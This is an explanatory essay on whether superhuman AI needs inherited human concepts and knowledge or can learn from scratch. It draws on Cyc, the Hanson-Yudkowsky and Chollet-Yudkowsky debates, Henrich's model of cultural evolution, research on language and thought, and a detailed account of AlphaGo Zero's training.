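# Does advanced AI need human concepts and human knowledge, or can it learn everything from scratch?

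## What the claim says and where it came from

People can give a machine an ability by supplying what they already know or by writing a program that learns through trial and error. Nearly every working AI system mixes the two, and researchers have argued about the proportions since the 1950s. The argument matters most for systems that would outdo people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers hold that such a system has to learn human language, concepts and accumulated knowledge before it can go beyond them. Others think that relying on human knowledge helps at first but later limits the system, and they expect a strong enough learner to discover what it needs on its own.

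*Inheritance* here means receiving knowledge, concepts or skills that people have worked out, whether through text, demonstrations, rules, rewards or tools. A system learns *from scratch*, or tabula rasa, when it starts from random behaviour and uses no human examples. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because people may still supply the rules, the reward and the learning algorithm.

### Necessity, efficiency and communication

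A person who says that advanced AI needs human knowledge may mean one of three things. The boldest is that no system can become superhuman in general, meaning better than people across the whole range of intellectual work, without inheriting human knowledge. This necessity claim is a universal negative, so one counterexample would disprove it, but no number of successful systems that did inherit human knowledge can prove it. Taken literally, it also fits poorly with human history, because humanity had no older civilisation to copy and still developed algebra and antibiotics, though over a very long time and with brains that evolution had prepared for some of the work. Someone could reply that no laboratory can wait that long, but that would show only that learning from scratch is impractical.

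The claim still has defenders. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists twenty-three properties that any general intelligence would supposedly need, and holds that even a single such mind has "collective preconditions" in transmission, institutions and incentives. Bakshi concedes that the evidence comes only from humans, and tries to manage this by keeping only those properties that any general intelligence would require. But with one example, it is very hard to tell which properties are required and which are accidental. Even if a general intelligence needs a culture, it might not need ours, since machines might pass knowledge among themselves.

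The efficiency claim is that inheriting human concepts and knowledge greatly reduces the computing, experiments or years needed to reach superhuman ability. The claim can be true to different degrees, and researchers can test it by training the same system with and without human material and comparing the resources each version needs. The answer may differ from field to field. It may also change during training, if human material that helps a system early on holds it back later.

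The communication claim is that a system must share human concepts if people are to instruct it, check its work and work alongside it. A *concept* is a way of grouping or describing things that a mind or a network uses to predict and decide. The communication claim could be true even if the necessity and efficiency claims were both false, since a machine might efficiently discover excellent physics without human concepts and still be useless to physicists.

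The examples of a Go program and a medical researcher show that one of the three claims can hold where another fails. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Human games are therefore unnecessary for superhuman Go. They don't even save much effort there, because a computer can play millions of games and the rules determine who won. But Go is one game, so this result doesn't settle the necessity claim, which concerns general ability. It doesn't settle the claim about communication either. An opponent only needs to see legal moves, but a professional who wanted to know *why* the program played a certain stone would immediately notice the lack of shared concepts.

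A machine that had to find cancer treatments with no medical knowledge to start from could not test a million patients overnight. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) illustrates this with the joke that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second. Each experiment takes months or years, and its result determines which experiments are worth doing next. The efficiency claim therefore looks very strong here, because the machine does not have to wait for any result it can take from a journal. The communication claim looks strong too, since doctors and regulators have to read the trial protocol, and "an acceptable side effect" is a human concept. But the example does not support the necessity claim, because the machine might rediscover medicine if it had centuries and willing subjects.

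### The channels of inheritance

Human knowledge reaches a machine by several routes, and a designer can close one while leaving the others wide open.

Recorded behaviour, such as game records, videos and logs of a driver's steering, is the most literal of them. It shows what people did but not why. Language can convey reasons as well as facts, and its vocabulary already divides the world into things people found worth naming. Rules and simulators are easier to overlook. A Go program receives the legal moves and a procedure for scoring the finished board, which give it a perfect model of its problem. No such model exists for the human body. Reward design is also inherited from people, because they decide what counts as success. Sometimes a computer can do the scoring automatically, by confirming a final answer or checking a proof, and researchers call this a *verifiable reward*. Finally,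 a system that uses tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a laboratory robot draws on knowledge that it does not itself contain.

*Human data* is a narrower term than inheritance. It covers the text, game records, videos and judgements that people produced and that designers use in training. AlphaGo Zero trained without human data but still inherited the rules of Go and the definition of winning. That qualification matters little in a board game, where the rules fit on a page, but in medicine, writing down the equivalent of the rules would be most of the science.

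### How the training works

In *imitation learning*, a system learns to predict or copy what people did. Given a situation, the system assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the system so that the action the person took becomes more probable. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the system gave the person's action a probability of one in eight, the penalty is 3 bits; at one in two, it is 1 bit.

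*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage in making a language model, applies the same idea to text. Bakshi writes that these systems learn to predict later tokens (words or pieces of words) from earlier ones. The model learns grammar and geography as far as they help it predict, without anyone telling it that they exist. The model produced by this stage, before any further training, is called a *base model*.

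In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned more reward. In *self-play*, it learns this way by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Neither method requires human examples or has a human standard built in as its target. But a system that never happens to earn a reward has nothing to learn from.

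Suppose a task takes ten steps, offers ten options at each step, and gives a reward only when all ten choices are right. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. If imitation has already given it an even chance of choosing correctly at each step, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. This illustrates the efficiency claim and explains why developers usually pretrain language models before applying reinforcement learning.

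The same arithmetic can also favour learning from scratch. If the right choice at one step is something people never do, a good imitator will assign it a tiny probability, perhaps one in a million where random behaviour would have given it one in ten. Imitating people then makes the solution harder to find. Whether imitation helps or hurts overall depends on how much of the solution people already have, and on whether the missing part is the kind of thing they would have tried.

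### Turing's pupil and McCarthy's advice

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to keep up a conversation with a human judge. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might write the whole program by hand in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it.

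Turing's description of learning by reward still applies. The learner becomes less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. He tried this on a simple machine, with little success. He also saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every "no". Determining a text of a thousand letters, each one of twenty-six, takes up to about 4,700 yes-or-no answers. A pupil that already knows English can guess many of the letters and needs far fewer. To get around the limit, Turing wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders.

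It is a good argument for the efficiency of language, but the bound applies only to a pupil that hears nothing except its teacher's verdicts. A program that plays a game also sees the board after every move, and it can learn much from those observations that it could not learn from the final score.

Turing suggested two ways to start teaching a machine and thought both should be tried. One was to begin with something abstract, such as chess. The other was to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil. This is an early statement of the difficulty behind the communication claim: a machine can learn what we teach it and still organise it in a way we can't follow.

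The American computer scientist John McCarthy put communication first. His *advice taker* was a design for a program that people could improve by telling it things. He presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and it appeared in the proceedings the next year. In a progress report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing the computer in declarative sentences, which state facts, as well as imperative ones, which give orders. In McCarthy's own example, someone tells the program that he is at his desk at home, that his car is at home too, that one can walk about a home and drive about a county, and that he wants to be at the airport. The program should deduce that he must walk to the car and drive. Nobody has to write a procedure for reaching airports, and if the car turns out to be at the garage, only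 the sentence about its location has to be replaced.

McCarthy added that a program can learn only what someone could in principle tell it. This has not held up as a general claim about learning, since neural networks have learned to judge Go positions in ways that nobody knows how to put into sentences. It is much more plausible as a condition on instructing and correcting a machine, and read that way it is a version of the communication claim.

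### Cyc

The advice taker needed somebody to write its sentences. Douglas Lenat took on that job in 1984 with Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wanted to fix two problems with the programs of the time. The programs were brittle, meaning they tended to fail on problems their builders had not foreseen, and adding knowledge to them took a lot of work. They hoped that one large store of general facts would help with both, since a program could fall back on it in unfamiliar situations and could take in a new fact by comparing it with similar old ones.

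This view grew out of disappointment with programs that started with little knowledge. Lenat's earlier program AM applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results and then stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed how little the programs knew at the start, and warned that whoever starts with little should not "expect to learn a lot quickly".

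Their main example of the power of knowledge was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For the formula C20H43N, the geometry of space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. The rules of chemical bonding cut these to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph to 1,284,792, and further chemical principles to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory measurement, then left exactly one. The series is impressive but slightly unfair. The last step cut the candidates by a factor of about a million, compared with about 40 for all the earlier steps combined, and its rules can't be used without a resonance reading of the sample. Part of the gain therefore came from new evidence about the molecule, not from what chemists already knew.

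The entries in Cyc were facts so obvious that people rarely write them down. Lenat (1995) gives examples: nobody eats while asleep; you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. To find such facts, the team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and encoded what the writer assumed the reader already knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought a program would need these facts to communicate with people. In their view, writers rely on something like a million shared concepts, and a program without most of these would be "awkward" to talk to. They guessed that it would need between 20 and 50 per cent of them.

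The plan had three stages. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program could learn faster by reading. It would then read until it reached the frontier of what humanity knows. After that it would have to make its own discoveries, because at the frontier "there is no one to tell you the next piece of knowledge". People who cite Cyc as the extreme case of faith in human knowledge tend to miss this last stage. Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed with those who favor learning from scratch that superhuman knowledge must come from discovery, but disagreed with them about where to start. They also allowed that for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, a large enough gain in speed might make knowledge unnecessary.

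They expected the million entries to take about two hundred person-years, a decade and $50 million. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that the project reached some 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but the promised take-off into independent learning never happened. Turing's sixty programmers would have needed 3,000 person-years, so his rejected estimate was closer to the actual figure than Lenat's. The system did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that it detected a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferring that they must know each other. But few researchers built on it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*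 (2025) calls the reception outside Lenat's company "lukewarm" and suggests that this was partly because the system was closed and proprietary.

Cyc's failure counts heavily against hand-written assertions as a way to give machines human knowledge, and against the idea that a few million of them would set off learning. It does not show that a machine is better off without human knowledge. Language models later learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text, even though Lenat had thought such facts too obvious for anyone to print. He never accepted that this made explicitly encoded knowledge redundant. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) objected that language models produce plausible answers that need not be correct. They proposed joining the models to a system like Cyc, in which a person can inspect every step of an argument and trace the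 source of each fact. By then the case for Cyc no longer rested on efficiency, and mostly concerned people's ability to check its reasoning.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the long series of blog posts in which they argued. Much of their disagreement depended on what ability consists of. A small team cannot quickly amass ability on its own if ability is mostly accumulated content, but perhaps it can if ability is mostly architecture, the design of the part that does the learning.

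Hanson argued from cases such as that of Douglas Engelbart, who had seen by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Even with such a large head start, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have changed much. Tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

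In *I Heart CYC*, a post of December 1, 2008, Hanson applied the idea to minds and defended Lenat's reading of Eurisko. He argued that architecture is overrated and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, since researchers keep starting each project afresh instead of adding to a common store of knowledge. He therefore expected machines to be able to use Cyc's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing.

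Yudkowsky thought this had the order of explanation backwards, because a mind produces content and the mind is what needs to be understood. He compared projects like Cyc to an attempt at arithmetic by people who don't know how addition works, so they enter sums one at a time, such as seven plus six is thirteen and seven plus seven is fourteen. Their machine can't do any sum they haven't entered, while a few lines of code for carrying digits would make the whole collection unnecessary. He thought words in a database were like levers snapped off a machine. The word "water" is useful to a person because it is connected to perception, memory and muscle control. Likewise, a child can learn a language from adults only because its brain already has the machinery for doing so, and copying the lessons without that machinery achieves nothing.

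Yudkowsky also responded to the Engelbart example. In comments on Hanson's posts, he pointed to cumulative advantage and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat better at making tools but didn't change their brains. An AI that improved its own way of learning would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky's precedent was the human brain. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and their brains have the same general plan, but no amount of teaching would enable a chimpanzee to do physics.

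The language models that followed did not fully fit either man's view. Hanson's forecast about Cyc failed, since machines learned from large amounts of unstructured human writing without needing the database, and a general learning method did what decades of hand-coding could not. This favours Yudkowsky. But the method worked by learning from an enormous amount of human content, which is closer to what Hanson had said a capable mind would need. The two resumed the dispute in 2017, over AlphaGo Zero.

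Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is less decisive than it looks, because it doesn't show how the difference in the brain helped humans. The comparison supports him if the difference made each person much better at solving problems. But if its main effect was to let people learn from one another and accumulate knowledge over generations, then the change in architecture mattered because it let people acquire that content, and the example supports Hanson at least as much.

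## Human beings: how much of one person's ability is inherited

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has long argued that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in how well they learn from one another. He is describing cultural inheritance. People also inherit some of their ability through genes, and it is hard to tell how much comes from each source.

*Cumulative culture* is the build-up of knowledge over generations, as each learns from the last and adds to it. Many animals learn traditions from each other, but a tradition can last a long time without improving. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a wheel that can turn forward but not back, because people keep one improvement until somebody adds the next. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes the results as behaviours that "no single human individual could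 invent on their own". Some of the evidence for this strong claim comes from people who had to try to invent such behaviours themselves.

### Explorers, toddlers and apes

Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, describes European explorers who were stranded in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. According to *The Secret of Our Success: A Review* (2018), the expedition had years' worth of food, fuel, desalinators and a well-stocked library. Ice trapped the ships, and the crew never worked out how to keep warm or feed themselves. Holmes (2016) notes in a magazine article that most of the men were young and healthy, with no children or old people to look after. The last of them starved in a region where the Inuit lived so comfortably that they called a nearby bay Uqsuqtuuq, "lots of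 fat".

Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia about fifteen years later, ran out of food on the way back and lived partly on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less toxic. The explorers had observed the local people, but what they copied did not remove the poison, so Burke and Wills starved even though their stomachs were full. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

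These men weren't learning from scratch. They had inherited a great deal of knowledge, including navigation and metallurgy, but not the local knowledge they needed. The stories therefore compare adults who had that local knowledge with adults who didn't. They show that intelligence and European science could not replace it within a few years, in a small group whose mistakes were fatal. They don't show what a group with more time would have found.

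The nardoo case also shows why some knowledge is hard for even a clever person to rediscover. Eating the fern relieved hunger at once and did its damage later. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) takes a similar example from Henrich, the root bitter manioc, which contains cyanide. Leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. People do better here to copy the whole recipe without understanding it, because a cook who reasoned from the taste would drop some of the steps and be sure she had improved the recipe.

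Henrich's other main evidence is a study in which psychologists gave young children and apes the same tasks. Children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks, especially learning from a demonstration. This fits the idea that the human advantage begins with learning from others. It is weaker evidence about adults, because a child's brain at that age still has years of growth ahead, and the ability to solve physical problems may mature later. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked to them.

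### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put the argument into a small mathematical model. Imagine a community in which N learners all try to copy the most skilled person at some craft, such as making nets. Copying usually goes wrong, so the typical learner ends up below the expert by an amount α. But the learners' results also vary, with a spread β, and now and then someone outdoes the expert through luck or experiment. In the next generation everyone copies whoever is best by then. The average skill changes in each generation by

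−α + β(ε + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a constant of about 0.577.

Henrich derived the formula by assuming that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The best of N people then exceeds the average by β ln N, so perfect copying would raise everyone by that much. Imperfect copying lowers the typical result by α. The long upper tail puts the average result βε above the typical one.

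Suppose α is 6 and β is 1. For a community of 100 learners, ln 100 is about 4.6 and the bracket comes to about 5.2, so the community loses about 0.8 units of skill per generation. Skill holds steady at about 227 learners, where ln N equals 6 − 0.577, and grows only above that. People in the smaller community are just as clever and try just as hard, but fewer of them get lucky, and their best person isn't skilled enough to make up for the losses in copying.

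The change in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, so doubling a community of any size adds only 0.69β to it. Cutting the copying loss by 0.69β would have the same effect, so a slightly better way of teaching can help as much as doubling the number of learners. Variation also helps, because if everyone made the same mistakes, nobody would ever surpass the expert and the group could at best keep its skill.

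The model predicts that a shrinking, isolated community may keep improving its simple techniques while it loses complicated ones. If the pool of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with α at 6 and β at 1 still improves, but by about 1.5 units per generation instead of 2.9. A harder skill, with α at 8 and the same β, goes from gaining 0.9 units per generation to losing 0.5.

### The dispute over Tasmania

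Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while people 200 kilometres away on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared, although stone tools got slightly better over the same period. Some archaeologists had explained the losses as sensible adjustments to the climate. Henrich replied that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place, had nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make.

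Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the example. They argued that in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. Their simulations found no link between population size and skill when learners copied only their parents or the most common behaviour. They also disputed the losses in Tasmania. Bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to produce. Of eight studies that had tested population size alongside other possible causes, only two found that it mattered.

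Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that people usually learn from their parents first and then from someone better. The original paper had already allowed for this. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so change is slower but the break-even number stays at 227. But this assumes that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average, since the formula gives no change when p is zero. If they lost as much as those who copy an expert, the break-even number would generally change.

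Henrich and colleagues also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill, and objected that most of the negative studies had counted the wrong people. The theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, and a small band that trades with its neighbours may belong to a large pool. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, found that even rare contact can enlarge this pool. In one of their simulations, a group of 200 people had about 40 tools when isolated and about 135 when an occasional migrant came from a group of 400. That could explain why the field studies conflict, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because archaeologists can seldom detect such rare visits. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, found that the size of each learner's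 network and the rate of copying errors usually matter more than the total population.

The evidence on population size is therefore mixed, and Tasmania is a poor example to rely on. But the two sides disagree much less about individuals. In their *Reply to Henrich et al.* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues explained that they had rejected only the use of population size to explain the archaeological record, not its relevance altogether. And a child who learns to hunt from her father instead of from the best hunter in the district still inherits the skill, so her example doesn't help the case for learning from scratch.

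### Words as ready-made concepts

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that people inherit many of the concepts they think with, as well as fairly specific knowledge such as recipes and net-making. A vocabulary contains distinctions that many generations found worth marking, including some that a person might not notice alone. It gives each child thousands of abstractions that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. On this view, language improves a learner's internal model of the world as well as communicating what is already in it.

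Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf adults who had never learned a conventional sign language and communicated with gestures developed at home. They lived in a society that counts and uses money, but this was evidently not enough for them to learn to represent exact numbers above three reliably.

It is less clear exactly what the homesigners were missing. A child who learns number words usually also learns a routine, reciting the words in a fixed order while pointing to one object after another, and the homesigners had neither. This matters little for the question of inheritance, because people pass on both. The example fits the efficiency claim well, but it doesn't support the necessity claim, because somebody must have invented number words without being taught them. It also doesn't show that the same concepts would be hard for machines. A computer represents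 exact whole numbers without language because engineers built arithmetic into it.

Lupyan and colleagues review several other kinds of evidence. Deaf children without access to a conventional sign language have trouble with some spatial reasoning and with *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some nonverbal reasoning tests and at recognising that a cherry and a brick are alike in colour. In experiments, people learn a category more easily when it has a name, and interfering with their use of language makes it harder to learn rules. The experiments are better evidence that language itself makes the difference, because children without a sign language also miss many conversations and much schooling, and a stroke seldom damages only the parts of the brain that handle language.

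The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues (2024) used brain imaging to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that language is a tool for communication and thought is independent of it. Hearing or reading sentences activates a particular network in the brain, but arithmetic, understanding other people's actions and theory of mind do not.

Lupyan and colleagues accept the imaging results but not the conclusion. Processes such as parsing a sentence may become specialised with practice, so that an adult's language network works separately from the rest of the brain. Language could still have shaped the rest while the person was growing up. Their best example is theory of mind, which children who get too little language are slow to develop, but which adults who lose language after a stroke mostly keep. One would expect this if people learn about other minds largely through conversation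 and no longer need it afterwards.

This answer works for concepts that people acquire through language and then use without it. It gives less support to the claim that adults think better with words, which has to rest on the experiments with naming and interference. But human ability could be partly inherited whether or not that claim is true. If Fedorenko is right that language serves communication, it is still the main way one generation's knowledge reaches the next. For example, a person can learn from a sentence that a plant is poisonous, and then reason about the plant without any words.

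Lupyan and colleagues extend their argument from people to machines, predicting that an AI trained without language would struggle with theory of mind, analogies and the wide range of skills that have nothing to do with survival. They acknowledge that the direct test would be to compare networks trained on text with networks trained on other data. They also note that language models see vastly more language than any person does. This is a reason for caution, because if a child and a language model need such different amounts of language, they may not be learning the same things from it.

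### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, argued against an *intelligence explosion*, in which AIs design ever better AIs until they far surpass people. He wrote that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools, science and other people, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He thought an AI with a superhuman brain would run into the same limit, and would probably achieve no more in our world than a smart person does. He argued that people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power if brains mattered most, and they don't. Chollet did expect civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, and he expected the machines to then contribute to civilisation as people do.

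In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's example of feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire normal language. He compared their case to eyesight. The part of the human brain that handles vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution tends to produce brains that depend on whatever their surroundings reliably provide, and human children have always had people around them. We therefore can't tell from feral children how much information a culture supplies.

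He is right about feral children, but the reply doesn't apply to Franklin's crew. Their brains had developed normally in a rich culture, and they still could not feed themselves in the Arctic.

Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero. A human Go master learns from other masters and a huge store of past games. No human could reinvent all of that alone and then beat professionals, but the program did so in three days. He asked why an "AGI Zero", a general intelligence that taught itself, couldn't similarly overtake what people know about reasoning and science. He argued that human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

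That counts against the necessity claim but leaves the question of speed open. Every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss. People working out how to eat nardoo had to judge by somebody's health, perhaps months later, and could not easily tell which step had caused the result. Yudkowsky conceded that any general learner needs some experience before it can solve a specific problem, but objected that Chollet had slid from "some" to "a lot", when the amount might be three days' worth instead of thirty years'. He may be right, but we can infer little from three days of Go about how long it would take to learn medicine.

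He also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine badly because speech is so slow. He may be right, and Henrich's formula also has strongly diminishing returns to numbers, since a thousand times as many learners add only about 6.9β. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess books as his opponents, so the match did not show how well one person could play without inherited chess theory.

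### Limits that machines may not share

When people die, their knowledge is lost unless they have passed it on. Yudkowsky observed that each new human has to start over "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge", and that people then have to share what they know through speech. If culture exists mainly to get around these limits, a machine without them might need culture much less.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed this in late 2021. Ngo had once been persuaded by the argument that AI would advance abruptly because humans had. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because he thought the human leap came partly from a sudden cultural shift that would not recur when people trained AIs. He said our ancestors would have developed more gradually if they had lived beside another intelligent species and learned its culture, as AI can learn from ours. Yudkowsky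 answered that AI would have advantages humans never had. Human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas people may be able to run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that it was hard at the time to improve a trained network's performance by giving it more computing power while it worked. That reply is now out of date. Lupyan and colleagues report that language models now do better on many tasks if they first produce intermediate text, which is one way to use more computing on a question.

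Henrich's model gives a rough idea of what perfect copying would change. A program can copy itself without loss, so α can be zero. If ten copies each try something different, with β at 1, and the next round starts from the best of them, the average rises by about 2.9 units per round. The human community with α at 6 needed 227 people to keep its average from falling. Machines could also build up their own culture, which researchers have tried to bring about in populations of artificial agents.

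But exact copying removes useful variation along with harmful errors. Ten thousand identical copies that all try the same thing learn no more than one would. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) found a related effect in models of human culture, where the effective number of learners can fall sharply when many people copy one source. The copies need to try different things, and they need a way to tell which attempt was best. Henrich's model assumes that learners know who is most skilled. Often that is the hardest thing to find out, as it was for people who judged nardoo by whether it filled the stomach.

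A machine may therefore not need culture to preserve what it has learned, but, as with cancer treatments, it could still save years by using the results of slow experiments that people have already done. If it knew enough biochemistry, it could predict that nardoo was dangerous without feeding the fern to anyone, but people learned that biochemistry from experiments too. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a much better reasoner would need far fewer experiments than people did. We can't tell how many fewer from the human case, because every scientist we could study has had a human brain.

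## Go: a program that discarded human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. People have played Go for thousands of years and passed on what they learned in proverbs, books and *joseki*, which are standard sequences of moves for the corners.

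AlphaGo Fan, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Lee worked in much the same way and beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, did not train on human games.

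### The training loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program built around a single neural network. The network takes as input the current position, the seven positions before it and whose turn it is. It outputs p, a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (one for each point on the board and one for passing), and v, an estimate of the game's outcome between −1 (the player to move loses) and 1 (that player wins). The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

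Before each move, the program looks ahead with a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. It runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that are already in the search tree, always choosing the one with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and

U = k · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

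Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The search therefore tries the moves with the highest P early. But U shrinks as a move gets more visits, so if the move keeps leading to bad positions, the search switches to others. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average for every move that led to it.

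The program then turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. If 800 of the 1,600 simulations went through one move, that move gets a probability of one half. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its moves at random according to π so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search may try moves the network gave a low probability.

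At the end of the game the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network, using positions from the latest 500,000 games, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result, 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, so the first term penalises a wrong forecast. The second term multiplies each move's search probability by the negative logarithm of the network's probability for that move, then adds up the products. It is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001. This term discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games.

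Suppose the network gave v as 0.6 and the player lost. The first term is then (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the search put all its weight on one move and the network had given that move a probability of one in eight, the second term is about 2.1. After an update, the network should be less confident about such positions and more inclined to suggest that move. This improves the next search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. A new network was used for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best.

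The second term is the penalty used in imitation learning, except that the network imitates its own search instead of a person. This is also how AlphaGo Zero got around the limit Turing had noticed on teaching by reward alone. The result of a game carries at most one bit of information, but the search produces a recommended move for every position in the game. This is possible because the program has the exact rules and can compute the position that any sequence of moves would lead to.

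### The comparison with human games

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same loss, but replaced π with the human player's move and gave much less weight to the forecast of the result. So the two networks differed mainly in whether they imitated people or a search.

The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 per cent right against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught one. According to the paper's text, it was also better at predicting who won professional games, but in the paper's table the self-taught network has the lower mean squared error, 0.177 against 0.207.

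The network had never trained on a human game, yet its first choice matched the professional's move in 49 per cent of positions, even though there are usually a hundred or more legal alternatives. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached 51.3 per cent. Much of what professionals do is evidently good Go that a strong enough learner will find without human games.

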